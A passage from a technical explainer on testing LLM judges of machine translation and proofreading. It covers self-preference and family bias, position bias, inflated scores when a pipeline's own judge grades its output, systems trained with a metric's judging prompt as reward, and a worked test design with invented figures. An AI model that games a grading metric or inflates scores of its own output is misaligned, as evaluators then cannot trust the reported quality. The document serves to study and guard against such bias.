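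ErrataBench also has no source texts in another language, so it can't test whether a proofreader misreads the source. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) used DeepL to translate English sentences into German, then GPT-4o to insert one serious error into each selected translation, such as a wrong number or a reversed negative. It was designed to test error detection, but it could also test correction if some translations were left without planted errors, to measure how much damage the proofreader does to them.

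Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A planted error, such as a wrong number, is a deliberate departure from the source, while a model that misreads an idiom usually writes a translation it would accept as correct, and other models might accept it too. A test with planted errors can compare proofreaders fairly on the same mistakes, but it can't show whether a given proofreader would notice the mistakes a given translator makes. Testing that requires using real drafts in the grid and having people mark the errors in at least a sample of them.

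## Do model judges favour their own writing?

A judge that ranks its own translation first may be biased, or its translation may be the best. Self-preference is the part of the ranking that the translation's quality doesn't justify. To measure it, researchers need a second estimate of quality, from people or from models unrelated to the judge.

Suppose models A and B each judge 100 pairs of translations. In every pair, one translation is the judge's own and the other is by a third model, C. Professional translators then choose from the same pairs without knowing who wrote what. (The figures are invented.)

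| Judge | Judge chose its own text | Translators chose that text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 | +2 |
| B | 55 | 40 | +15 |

B seems to favour its own writing more than A does, although A has the higher raw win rate. B chose its own translation over C's in 15 more pairs than the translators did, and the translators thought C's translations were better overall. A chose its own in only 2 more pairs than the translators, who agreed that A usually beats C. A difference of 2 could easily be chance.

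### Early measurements

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. The judges gave their own answers higher scores, which the researchers interpreted as self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, published by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng in 2024, reported that models can recognise their own text and that models better at this tended to favour their own text more strongly.

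Panickssery and colleagues measured the preference by comparing the scores a judge gave its own texts with those it gave other models' texts. This method has the same weakness as the raw win rate. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that comparing a judge's score for its own text with a person's score for the same text can also mislead, because a judge that scores all texts leniently would seem to favour its own.

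### The DBG score

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts with independent ones, as in the invented example. The judge compares its own text with another model's, and sees each pair in both orders. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on the same pairs, and their majority vote is the "gold" verdict. The DBG score is the win rate the judge gives its own texts minus the win rate those texts get from the gold verdicts.

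The mathematics behind it separates the difference in quality, δ, from the judge's bias towards its own text, *b*:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a difference into a probability. If the two texts are equally good, δ is 0 and an unbiased judge chooses each half the time. With a bias of 0.4, the judge chooses its own text about 60% of the time, a DBG score of 10 points. If its own text is far better, with δ = 3, the same bias only raises the figure from 95.3% to 96.8%. A bias therefore changes the most verdicts when the texts are close in quality.

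The table shows four judges that compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Judge | Win rate by its own verdict | Gold win rate | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B chose its own answers most often, but the gold judges almost completely agreed with its choices. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a higher win rate than Llama did (52.3% against 50.0%), but the gold judges rated those answers higher still, so the gap is not clear evidence of self-preference.

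Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased towards their own answers. When each model judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7%, while Qwen2.5 14B had 2.1%. However, the score can't distinguish real favouritism from random choices by a very weak judge. If a judge's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42%, the difference between the two.

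In translation, one reported effect is much smaller. On German-to-English text from WMT's 2019 test, Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference score of 2.5% when its translations competed with Qwen2.5 7B's, or about 12 extra wins in 500 segments. The gold verdict is uncertain by about that much. In a check on 100 AlpacaEval instructions, one model's win rate was 66% by the gold verdict and 63% by human annotators, and the two agreed on 74% of the individual pairs.

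### Favouring the family

*Play Favorites* estimates several effects at once using a regression, a statistical model that divides each score into parts:

judge's score = baseline + leniency + β × human rating + γ + λ + adjustment for the quality being rated

The leniency term accounts for judges that score every model's writing generously, and β measures how closely a judge's scores follow the human ratings. The self-preference term, γ, applies only when the judge wrote the text, and the family term, λ, only when a related model did, such as an older Claude model when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is judging. The last term accounts for differences between qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness.

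Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If people rate the judge's own text and another model's text at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The regression used 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models, and three trained annotators rated each text. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. A developer who replaces a judge with another model from the same company may therefore keep some of the bias.

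The effects were small but could still change a ranking. Most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bias. Noise in the human ratings could make the bias look larger than it is. If the ratings don't reflect part of a real difference in quality, that part may appear as favouritism in the regression.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without human ratings. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, and each model scored all the captions. The researchers adjusted the average scores for how strict each judge was and how well each writer did. After this adjustment, all twelve judges scored their own captions above the average from all the judges, and models within some families also favoured each other's captions. The adjusted figures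 measure how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is, but not how many points the bias adds.

### Judges of translation

Translation studies have found effects ranging from almost nothing to about half a place in a ranking of three. The largest come from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, who had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate human-written texts and then judge all three translations. They converted the scores to ranks and measured bias as

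bias = rank the judge gives itself − average rank the other two give it

If Gemini ranks its own translations 1.3 on average and the other two rank them 1.6, its bias is −0.3, where a negative number means self-preference.

| Judge | Low-resource language to English | English to low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.44 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

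The bias was clear only for translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges respond more to their own patterns of writing in this direction. The bias could also arise because a model that misreads a Bemba sentence while translating may misread it again while judging. Such misreading is less likely when the source is English.

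The only standard here is the judgements of the other two models, so their biases affect the result too. The researchers chose these languages because all three models scored almost perfectly on widely used ones, which made self-preference hard to measure.

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model judge against human preferences. In the FiRE method, a language model compares two translations separately on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. The translation that wins on more criteria wins overall, with faithfulness as the first tie-breaker. Three annotators also compared about 1,600 pairs each for English to Chinese and Russian to Chinese. On pairs where the annotators had a preference, FiRE with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge agreed with their overall choice 65.3% of the time for English to Chinese and 70.1% for Russian to Chinese.

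Gao and colleagues tested self-preference by having the November 2024 version of GPT-4o judge translations by the August version, and Qwen2.5 judge translations by Qwen2. Both judges favoured their predecessor's translations more than human annotators did, on every criterion and in both directions. Since the annotators compared the same texts, better translations alone can't explain this. However, the test measured preference for an earlier version's translations rather than the judge's own.

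### First or second place

The order of the two translations can also influence the verdict. When Gao and colleagues swapped the translations, the seven judges changed about a third of their English-to-Chinese verdicts on each criterion.

Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the first and second translations equally often. When comparing style, GPT-4o chose the first translation 70.0% of the time and the second 29.5%. Qwen2.5 72B chose the first 32.8% of the time and the second 63.8%. If a test always listed the judge's own translation first, GPT-4o would seem to prefer its own translations and Qwen2.5 would seem to prefer the others, even if neither had a self-preference.

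DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the annotators was more stable when the criteria were combined. After the swap, its agreement dropped from 68.7% to 59.0% on fluency and from 61.4% to 49.8% on style, but its overall agreement barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.9%. The overall figure can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, and about a quarter of those verdicts depended on the order.

The judges also rarely declared a tie when comparing fluency or style. GPT-4o did so for only 2.2% of the English-to-Chinese pairs that the annotators considered equally fluent. In the rest, it picked a winner where the annotators saw no difference, so the order of the translations or familiar wording could have decided the result.

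### Three judges and a round trip

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the translation company RWS, reports the smallest effect. Each model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. Three small models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, compare the original English with the version that comes back. They score how much of the meaning survived, from 1 (substantially lost) to 5 (fully preserved).

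In one example sentence, the speaker says "I'm not saying he lied" and adds that his figures don't match the source documents. If the returned version keeps the words but loses the implied accusation, it should score 3.

To measure self-preference, Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same text. Judges gave their own model's output an extra 0.035 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056), which is less than 1% of the scale's 4-point range. They gave an extra 0.025 points on average to output from any model made by their own company, mostly because of the Google judge. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect on the final score to about a third of these amounts.

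The task probably keeps the bias small, because the judges always have the original English for comparison and are told not to penalise differences in wording. In a direct test of translation, by contrast, judges have to read the source language and often weigh style as well as meaning.

As a check, three linguists scored 300 of the round trips, and their average agreed fairly well with the judges' average (*r* = 0.78, where 1 would be perfect). However, individual judges correlated more closely with each other (about 0.83) than with individual linguists (about 0.65), so the judges may share preferences that people don't have. The 0.035 would not include any preference common to all three judges, because it is measured by comparing each judge with the others.

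### Familiar wording, style and training

The simplest explanation is that judges favour predictable text, and a model's own wording is usually predictable to it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this using perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable. The model judges gave low-perplexity texts higher scores than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written them.

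This would also explain family preference, since related models learn from similar data and are likely to assign high probability to similar wording. It suggests that hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, because the judge responds to the wording. It also fits the correlation with self-recognition that Panickssery and colleagues reported, because familiar wording could lead a model both to recognise a text as its own and to rate it highly.

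Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score against the 70B version fell from 18.7% to 7.2% after a rewrite meant to make the text attractive. For Qwen2.5 7B, a humorous rewrite lowered the score from 8.4% to 5.9%. Style seems to matter, but rewriting also changes how predictable the text is, so the experiment doesn't separate the two. Rewriting could also have made the two sets of answers more equal in quality, which would lower the DBG score of a judge that was partly guessing.

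Another possible cause, suggested but not tested by Gao and colleagues, is that models are trained on a lot of their own output during later training, especially reinforcement learning, and come to prefer it. Later training can't be the only cause, because the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, had a DBG score of 25.6% in one comparison, while the instruction-trained version scored 0.2%.

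Some evidence suggests that shared training data reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, and the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives two sets of scores for the standard instruction-trained versions, 10.5% and 2.1% in one place and 6.1% and 7.6% in another.

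### When the preference is deserved

A model that translates well may prefer its own work because that work is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues raised this possibility in the title of a 2025 paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, which focuses on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A model that solves a problem correctly and then prefers its own solution to a wrong one has judged well. According to the gold judges, QwQ-32B also deserved almost all of its 93.0% win rate on general instructions.

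A model can judge its own work accurately on average and still be unreliable on the parts it got wrong. In *Verification Mirage*, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. If a translator gets 95 of 100 segments right, its favourable ratings of its own work will usually be justified, but it may also approve the other five. A proofreader is supposed to fix those five, so such a judge could miss most of the proofreader's useful work.

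On matters of taste, whether a judge favours its own writing depends on whose preferences are the standard. Gao and colleagues' annotators agreed less about style than about faithfulness. Suppose a judge writes in a formal tone that most readers find stiff, and gives high scores to translations in that tone. The regression in *Play Favorites* would count this as self-preference, but a client who wants formal translations might consider the scores correct.

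### A text with two authors

These measurements all concern texts with one author, but a proofread translation has two, and the judge may be related to either. If judges favour familiar wording, a judge related to the translator is likely to score the draft too high, which makes proofreading look less useful. A judge related to the proofreader is likely to score the correction too high.

In Microsoft's test of Critique, GPT wrote the reports, Claude revised them and GPT-5.2 scored the results. If the single-model reports used for comparison also came from GPT, a preference for GPT's wording would have understated the benefit of Claude's revision.

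None of these studies measures whether a judge favours a translation that the same model has proofread. The paraphrasing experiment in *Pride and Prejudice* comes close, since models scored another system's translations more generously after rewording them. However, the models weren't trying to correct the translations, and they didn't score each other's versions.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested the reverse situation, in which a model decides whether to accept a correction to its own draft. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke an instruction, the program confirmed that a small edit would fix it. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model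 judged the same edit in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts, though a small effect is possible. The other models varied greatly in strictness, which makes the difference hard to interpret. When models rejected a fix to their own draft, they nearly always named a fault in the fix. In one case, adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

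This is mildly reassuring about using the translator to review a proofreader's changes. But fixing a broken instruction leaves little room for taste, while many changes to a translation are choices between acceptable phrases. A preference for familiar wording would have the most influence on those choices.

In a direct test, two proofreaders, A and B, would correct the same drafts from a third model. Each would then score both sets of corrections, and people would score them too. Here is an invented result on a scale from 0 to 100.

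| Scored by | Corrected by A | Corrected by B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 81 | +1 |
| Model A | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| Model B | 81 | 83 | −2 |

Compared with human judges, each model favours its own corrections by 3 points. If familiar wording is the cause, this advantage should be larger where the proofreader changed more words, because a light edit leaves most of the translator's text unchanged.

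Even a much smaller bias could matter, because proofreading often improves a translation only slightly. The 0.035 points in M-GATE would be about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. North Small Translate gained 0.8 points on the WMT26 test set by correcting its own drafts.

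## What else can mislead the grading, and how can a test guard against it?

A judge can give misleading scores even if it doesn't favor its own writing. For example, the pipeline may have used the same judge to choose its output, or the reference translation may come from one of the systems being tested. Most of these problems are easy to avoid, but the evaluator has to plan for them before running the test.

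### When the pipeline's own judge gives the grade

Many pipelines use a judge to decide which draft to keep or when to stop revising. This favors text that the judge scores highly, so if the same judge also grades the final text, its score is likely to be too high. Researchers call this metric interference.

*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a pipeline that translates classical Sanskrit verse into English. Two models from Google's Gemma family write the drafts. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, is also the internal judge, which chooses between drafts and sends weak ones back for revision. GPT-4o mini, from a different company, scored each finished translation and had no influence on it.

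The researchers ran 12 versions of the pipeline on 1,000 verses. The internal judge scored every version's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher, out of 100, than the external judge did. The table shows four versions, with the internal scores calculated from the published gaps.

| Version | External judge | Internal judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 85.27 | 88.11 | 2.84 |
| Self-refinement | 85.39 | 91.04 | 5.65 |
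| Full pipeline | 85.90 | 91.33 | 5.43 |
| Best of five drafts | 85.58 | 92.37 | 6.79 |

Choosing the best of five drafts raised the internal judge's score by 4.26 points but the external judge's score by only 0.31. A team that relied on the internal judge would have reported a large improvement that the independent scores barely showed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the whole gap to self-preference, but it could also come from a lenient internal judge or from selection, since picking the highest-scoring draft inflates its score even when the judge has no bias. Suppose five drafts are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations too high, or about 3.5 points. Scoring the chosen draft again with the same judge would remove this inflation. It wouldn't remove the effect of a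 consistent bias toward, say, a formal tone, because the judge would have picked the most formal draft and would overrate it again.

The single-pass gap of 2.84 can't come from selection, since there was only one draft. It could come from leniency or from self-preference, here a preference for Gemma's wording. The experiment can't separate the two because every translation came from a Gemma model. Having both judges also score translations by an unrelated model would help. Leniency would be the likely cause if the gap stayed near 2.84, and self-preference if the gap disappeared.

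Selection probably explains much of the other 4 points in the best-of-five version, but that version also used a setting that makes wording more random. In the versions with revision, Gemma rewrote the text as well as judging it, which may have made the wording more familiar to the judge.

A test can guard against misleading grades by keeping one judge out of the pipeline and adding a different kind of measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues did both, and their added measure was chrF++, which compares the output with a published translation. The chrF++ score rose from 29.27 for the single pass to 30.33 for the full pipeline, which supports the external judge's finding of a small real gain.

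### Systems tuned to the metric

The same problem can start much earlier, when developers train a system to score well on a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an automatic ranking of that year's systems, released before the human ratings were ready. It combines scores from two language-model judges and three trained metrics. The WMT25 organisers cautioned that the ranking might favour systems that produce several translations and use a metric to choose one. Some participants had also used the ranking's judging prompt as a reward in training.

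Using several metrics helps only if they fail in different ways, but the scores of trained metrics often rise and fall together. In translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first overall and had the highest score on all three trained metrics, tied on one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth, but GPT-4.1, one of the two judges, gave it 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Either tuning or dialect could explain the disagreement. Lavie and colleagues report that some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that an automatic metric can miss.

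The automatic ranking also influenced which systems people rated. The organisers couldn't afford human evaluation of every entry, so they used the ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair. If the metrics underrated a good system, people might never have rated it. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results.

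Lavie and colleagues tested how much tuning distorts the metrics. They measured how well each metric's ranking of systems agreed with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a metric with no information would score about 0.5. They then removed systems that might have been tuned to a metric. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a common target for tuning, but barely changed for GPT-4.1 (0.849 to 0.840). They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. For a proofreader, that includes any judge that selected its training corrections.

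### Scores that contradict the error list

In the Sanskrit study, the judge had to list errors and give a total score. The total should have been 100 minus 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one. GPT-4o mini's total differed from the score implied by its own list on 96.4% of items, by an average of 16.4 points.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ignored the judge's stated total and had a program calculate the score from the list. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also helped, but the judge still got 79.3% of the totals wrong, by an average of 8.5 points. Scores for the same translations with and without the examples correlated only moderately (*r* = 0.47, where 1 would be perfect), so small changes to the prompt can change the result considerably.

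Calculating the total in a program makes the score consistent with the list of errors, but the list itself can be wrong. GPT-4o mini listed an average of 3.2 errors per verse for both the single pass and the full pipeline, and its average penalty was close to the 15 points deducted for three major errors. All 12 versions averaged between 85.2 and 85.9. The translations may really have been that similar, or the judge may tend to list about three errors whatever it reads. Giving it excellent human translations and deliberately bad ones would show whether the number of errors changes as it should. The study had no human ratings, so it also can't show whether the calculated or the stated total was closer to the true quality.

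Repeated scoring of the same text gave a standard deviation of 1.45 points. That is too much variation to judge a single verse, because the whole pipeline gained only 0.63 points. But in a comparison of two averages over 1,000 verses, this variation adds only about 0.06 points of uncertainty to the difference.

### References made from machine translation

In WMT25, professional translators wrote most references from scratch. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people edit machine translations into references, or to generate and select references automatically. These methods are cheaper, but they can give some systems an advantage.

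Suppose system A translates "Non parliamo italiano." as "We do not speak Italian." An editor finds nothing wrong with it, so it becomes the reference. System A now has a TER of 0. System B's translation, "We don't speak Italian.", is just as good, but it needs two edits to match a reference of six words (counting the full stop), which gives it a TER of 0.33.

When a reference translation is based on one system's output, that system benefits most in the grading, followed by related systems with similar wording. In a translator-proofreader test, if the draft comes from that same system, a proofreader that changes little has an advantage, as in the experiments by Marmonier and colleagues. If the draft comes from elsewhere, a proofreader related to the reference's system can score higher just by replacing good wording with its own.

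Judges without a reference may also rank edited machine translation above human translation from scratch. At WMT26, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rank human and machine translations without references. Human translations made by post-editing machine output had an average rank of 1.3, while those made from scratch averaged 13.3. Only two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both kinds. In each, the post-edited version ranked 1st and the version from scratch ranked 15th.

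Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The post-edited versions may be more polished, or the judge may be more tolerant of translations that follow the source's structure and penalise a human translator's freer choices. They had no human ratings to test either explanation. If the second is right, the judge would undervalue a proofreader that made a literal draft more natural.

Writing references from scratch doesn't guarantee good ones. In WMT25, human annotators placed the English-to-Chinese references between 11th and 13th among 19 entries, and the Russian ones between 9th and 11th. chrF's agreement with human rankings was 0.15 lower in the three language pairs with poor references than in those with the best ones. Several language-model judges that use no references did better in the pairs with poor references, but these were translations into Russian, Chinese and German, which most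 models handle better than Icelandic or Estonian. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reference quality from that of the judge's ability in the language.

An evaluator who needs references can generate them with a system unrelated to every model in the test, or use two references from different sources. Repeating the ranking without any reference also helps. If the system that produced the reference then drops several places, its lead probably came from wording similar to the reference.

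### Reliable averages and unreliable single scores

The table gives average system-level and segment-level results from WMT25's scoring task for the 14 language pairs with references. The segment-level figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge agreed with the human annotator, including ties.

| Judge or metric | Texts it receives | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
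| Claude 4 | Source, translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems best, but on single segments it did worse than chrF, which only counts shared characters. It also did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a control that never receives the source, so it can't check the meaning. Lavie and colleagues found these results surprising. They suspect that the harder texts, longer segments and wider range of languages contributed, but call for more analysis.

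The correction task described earlier used the change in COMETKiwi score as its official measure. This is a problem because COMETKiwi did barely better at ranking systems than Sentinel-src, which gives every translation of a segment the same score. COMETKiwi may have done better in the correction task, which compared a draft with its correction instead of ranking 20 systems, some of them tuned to related metrics. Still, without human ratings, the small gains and losses in COMETKiwi score there are weak evidence.

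Averaging over many segments reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose one proofreader is truly 2 points better than another, and the judge's score differences on single segments have a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single segment, the judge scores the better proofreader higher only 54% of the time. With an average over 400 independent segments, that rises to about 98%. But if the judge also has a bias of 3 points towards the weaker proofreader, the weaker one will get the higher average over 400 segments about 84% of the time, and adding more segments will increase that percentage.

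A judge's average over a large test is more reliable than its verdict on a single correction. This is a particular problem for pipelines that use a judge to accept or reject each correction.

### How large must a difference be?

Lavie and colleagues estimated thresholds for other metrics the same way as the COMETKiwi thresholds described earlier. They checked whether human ratings differed significantly for each pair of systems, then fitted a curve giving the probability of a significant difference for each size of gap in the metric. They repeated this using significant differences in the metric's own scores instead of the human ratings. The table shows the gaps that give 80% confidence.

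| Judge or metric | Significant in its own scores | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, from 0 to 100 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4, from 0 to 100 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| COMET-22, from 0 to 1 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| BLEU, from 0 to 100 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

In the Amazon experiment, splitting diagnosis from repair added at most 0.55 points in German, or 0.0055 on the COMET-22 scale used here. That gain falls between the two thresholds, so human ratings might not show it. Retrieved examples added 3.36 points, or 0.034, well above both thresholds.

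Lavie and colleagues stress that these thresholds don't replace a significance test or human ratings. The thresholds also depend on the judge's prompt and on the number of segments people rated, so a threshold for GPT-4.1 shouldn't be applied to another model.

### Testing the judge with difficult cases

Averages can hide a judge's specific weaknesses, so WMT25 invited researchers to build challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to make judges fail. One set, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi often scored them highly, so a proofreader that adds a sentence of its own could also receive a higher score than it deserves.

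Another set, GAMBIT+, pairs translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of a person's occupation, where the source doesn't specify it. A fair judge should give both versions nearly the same score. Every system the researchers analysed scored the two differently, with gaps from less than 4% to more than 100%. Most favoured the masculine version overall, but often preferred the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. A proofreader could therefore gain or lose points by changing a nurse's gender, even if the source allows either.

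Judges are also less reliable in languages with little training data. Across 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages, most metrics correlated with human scores at below 0.4. For translation from Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was about 0.1.

Some judges failed to recognise very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues looked at translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, often because they were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For English to Serbian, a second human annotator identified these with an F1 of 86%. GPT-4.1 reached 74%, but GEMBA-v2, a prompted judge that did well at ranking systems, reached only 29%.

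An evaluator can check for such failures before the main test by giving the judge a few dozen deliberately broken texts, such as an empty translation, an untranslated copy of the source, a translation in the wrong language, and a good translation followed by an irrelevant paragraph. A judge that scores any of these highly needs a better prompt or should be replaced.

### Checking a panel of judges against a person

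Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled 3,000 of the translations as valid or as containing a minor or major error, and a majority vote decided each label. The judges had a published English translation for comparison and didn't know which model had written each translation.

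Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the same translations.

| Label from the judges | Metzger: valid | Metzger: minor error | Metzger: major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 208 | 4 | 1 |
| Minor error | 96 | 69 | 5 |
| Major error | 6 | 26 | 85 |

The judges missed only 5 of the 190 translations that Metzger considered faulty, but they reported errors in 102 translations that Metzger considered valid. More than half of the errors they reported as minor were false alarms by this standard. In a proofreading test, such judges could reward a proofreader for changing phrases that were already acceptable.

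The 500 translations weren't a random sample, because Metzger deliberately included many difficult and disputed cases. Agreement on ordinary passages is probably higher than the 72.4% in this sample. Metzger was also the only human annotator, so some of the disagreements could be annotation mistakes or matters of interpretation.

The study also contains an example of metric interference. The same three judges scored the translations again without the published version, and Metzger tested how well low scores identified major errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.970 against the judges' own earlier labels and 0.924 against Metzger's. Part of the first figure may reflect the judges agreeing with themselves, although the human-labelled sample was also harder.

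The translators and a fourth model of similar strength did worse as judges, scoring 0.885 against the first panel's labels and 0.789 against Metzger's. None of them judged its own translations, so even a judge unrelated to the translator has to be good at the language.

### A complete test

Suppose a team wants to know whether model B improves model A's English-to-German translations, and whether A could do as well by revising its own drafts. (The results in this example are invented.) The team chooses 100 documents of 10 segments each, preferably published after both models' training ended. Before running anything, it writes down the prompts, the comparisons it will make and the smallest gain worth paying for. Bhardwaj and colleagues also chose their 12 versions and ten comparisons in advance, and adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

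Models A and B each translate every document once, and the team saves the drafts. Each model then corrects both sets of drafts in new conversations, which gives two drafts and four corrections of every segment. The team can then compare corrections that have all had two passes. Comparing B's correction of A's draft with A's correction of the same draft shows the value of a second model. Comparing B's correction of A's draft with B's correction of its own draft shows whether starting from A's draft helped.

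The team also runs one of the pairings a second time. If two runs of the same pairing differ by 0.5 points, a 0.4-point lead for another pairing means little. When a model returns nothing or copies the source, the team counts that as a bad translation instead of dropping it, as Metzger did with two such failures. When the judge fails to return a usable score, the team records the score as missing, because a zero would penalize the translation for the judge's failure.

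Before grading, the team removes remarks such as "Here is the corrected translation" and gives each version a random code. Neither the judge nor the human raters know which texts are drafts, or who wrote or corrected them. Codes don't hide a familiar style, so the judge comes from a third company and had no part in the translations. It scores each version separately so that order and contrast don't affect the results. It lists the errors, and a program calculates the total.

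Two professional translators then rate all six versions of the segments in 20 randomly chosen documents, which makes 200 segments. Their ratings, put on the same scale as the judge's, can correct its result for the whole test:

corrected gain = judge's gain on all segments + (human gain − judge's gain on the rated segments)

Suppose B's corrections raise the judge's scores for A's drafts by 2.0 points over all 1,000 segments. On the 200 segments that translators also rated, the gain is 2.2 points in the judge's scores and 1.2 in the translators'. The corrected gain is 2.0 + (1.2 − 2.2) = 1.0 points.

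If the team adds difficult segments to the sample that people rate, it must give those segments less weight in the average. In Metzger's sample of 3,000, which contained many risky passages, the judges found major errors in 6.9% of the translations. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

The margin of error has to allow for the fact that segments from the same document resemble each other. If a proofreader misunderstands a recurring term, it may make the same mistake ten times. With *m* segments per document and a correlation of ρ between the results for segments in the same document, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

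1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 10 segments per document and a correlation of 0.2 between segments in the same document, the variance of the average score is 2.8 times what it would be if the segments were independent, so the 1,000 segments contain about as much information as 357 independent ones. If the judge scores B's corrections an average of 1.2 points higher than A's self-corrections, and the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across segments, treating the segments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.1. Accounting for the correlation within documents widens the interval to between −0.4 and 2.8, which includes zero, so the lead might not be real.

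The team can estimate the interval by resampling. A program draws 100 documents at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the segments and versions of each document together. It does this several thousand times, recalculates the result for each draw, and takes the middle 95%. To include the uncertainty in the human ratings, it draws the rated and unrated documents separately and recalculates the corrected gain each time. The Sanskrit test had 1,000 verses from only 12 works, and its significance tests appear to treat the verses as independent. Its interval for the full pipeline's gain, from 0.30 to 0.97 points, may therefore be too narrow.

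Finally, the team counts repairs and damage separately. The Sanskrit pipeline gained 0.63 points on average over the single pass, but only 397 verses scored higher, while 294 scored lower and 308 stayed the same. In the invented test, the human raters find 50 of A's 200 rated drafts faulty.

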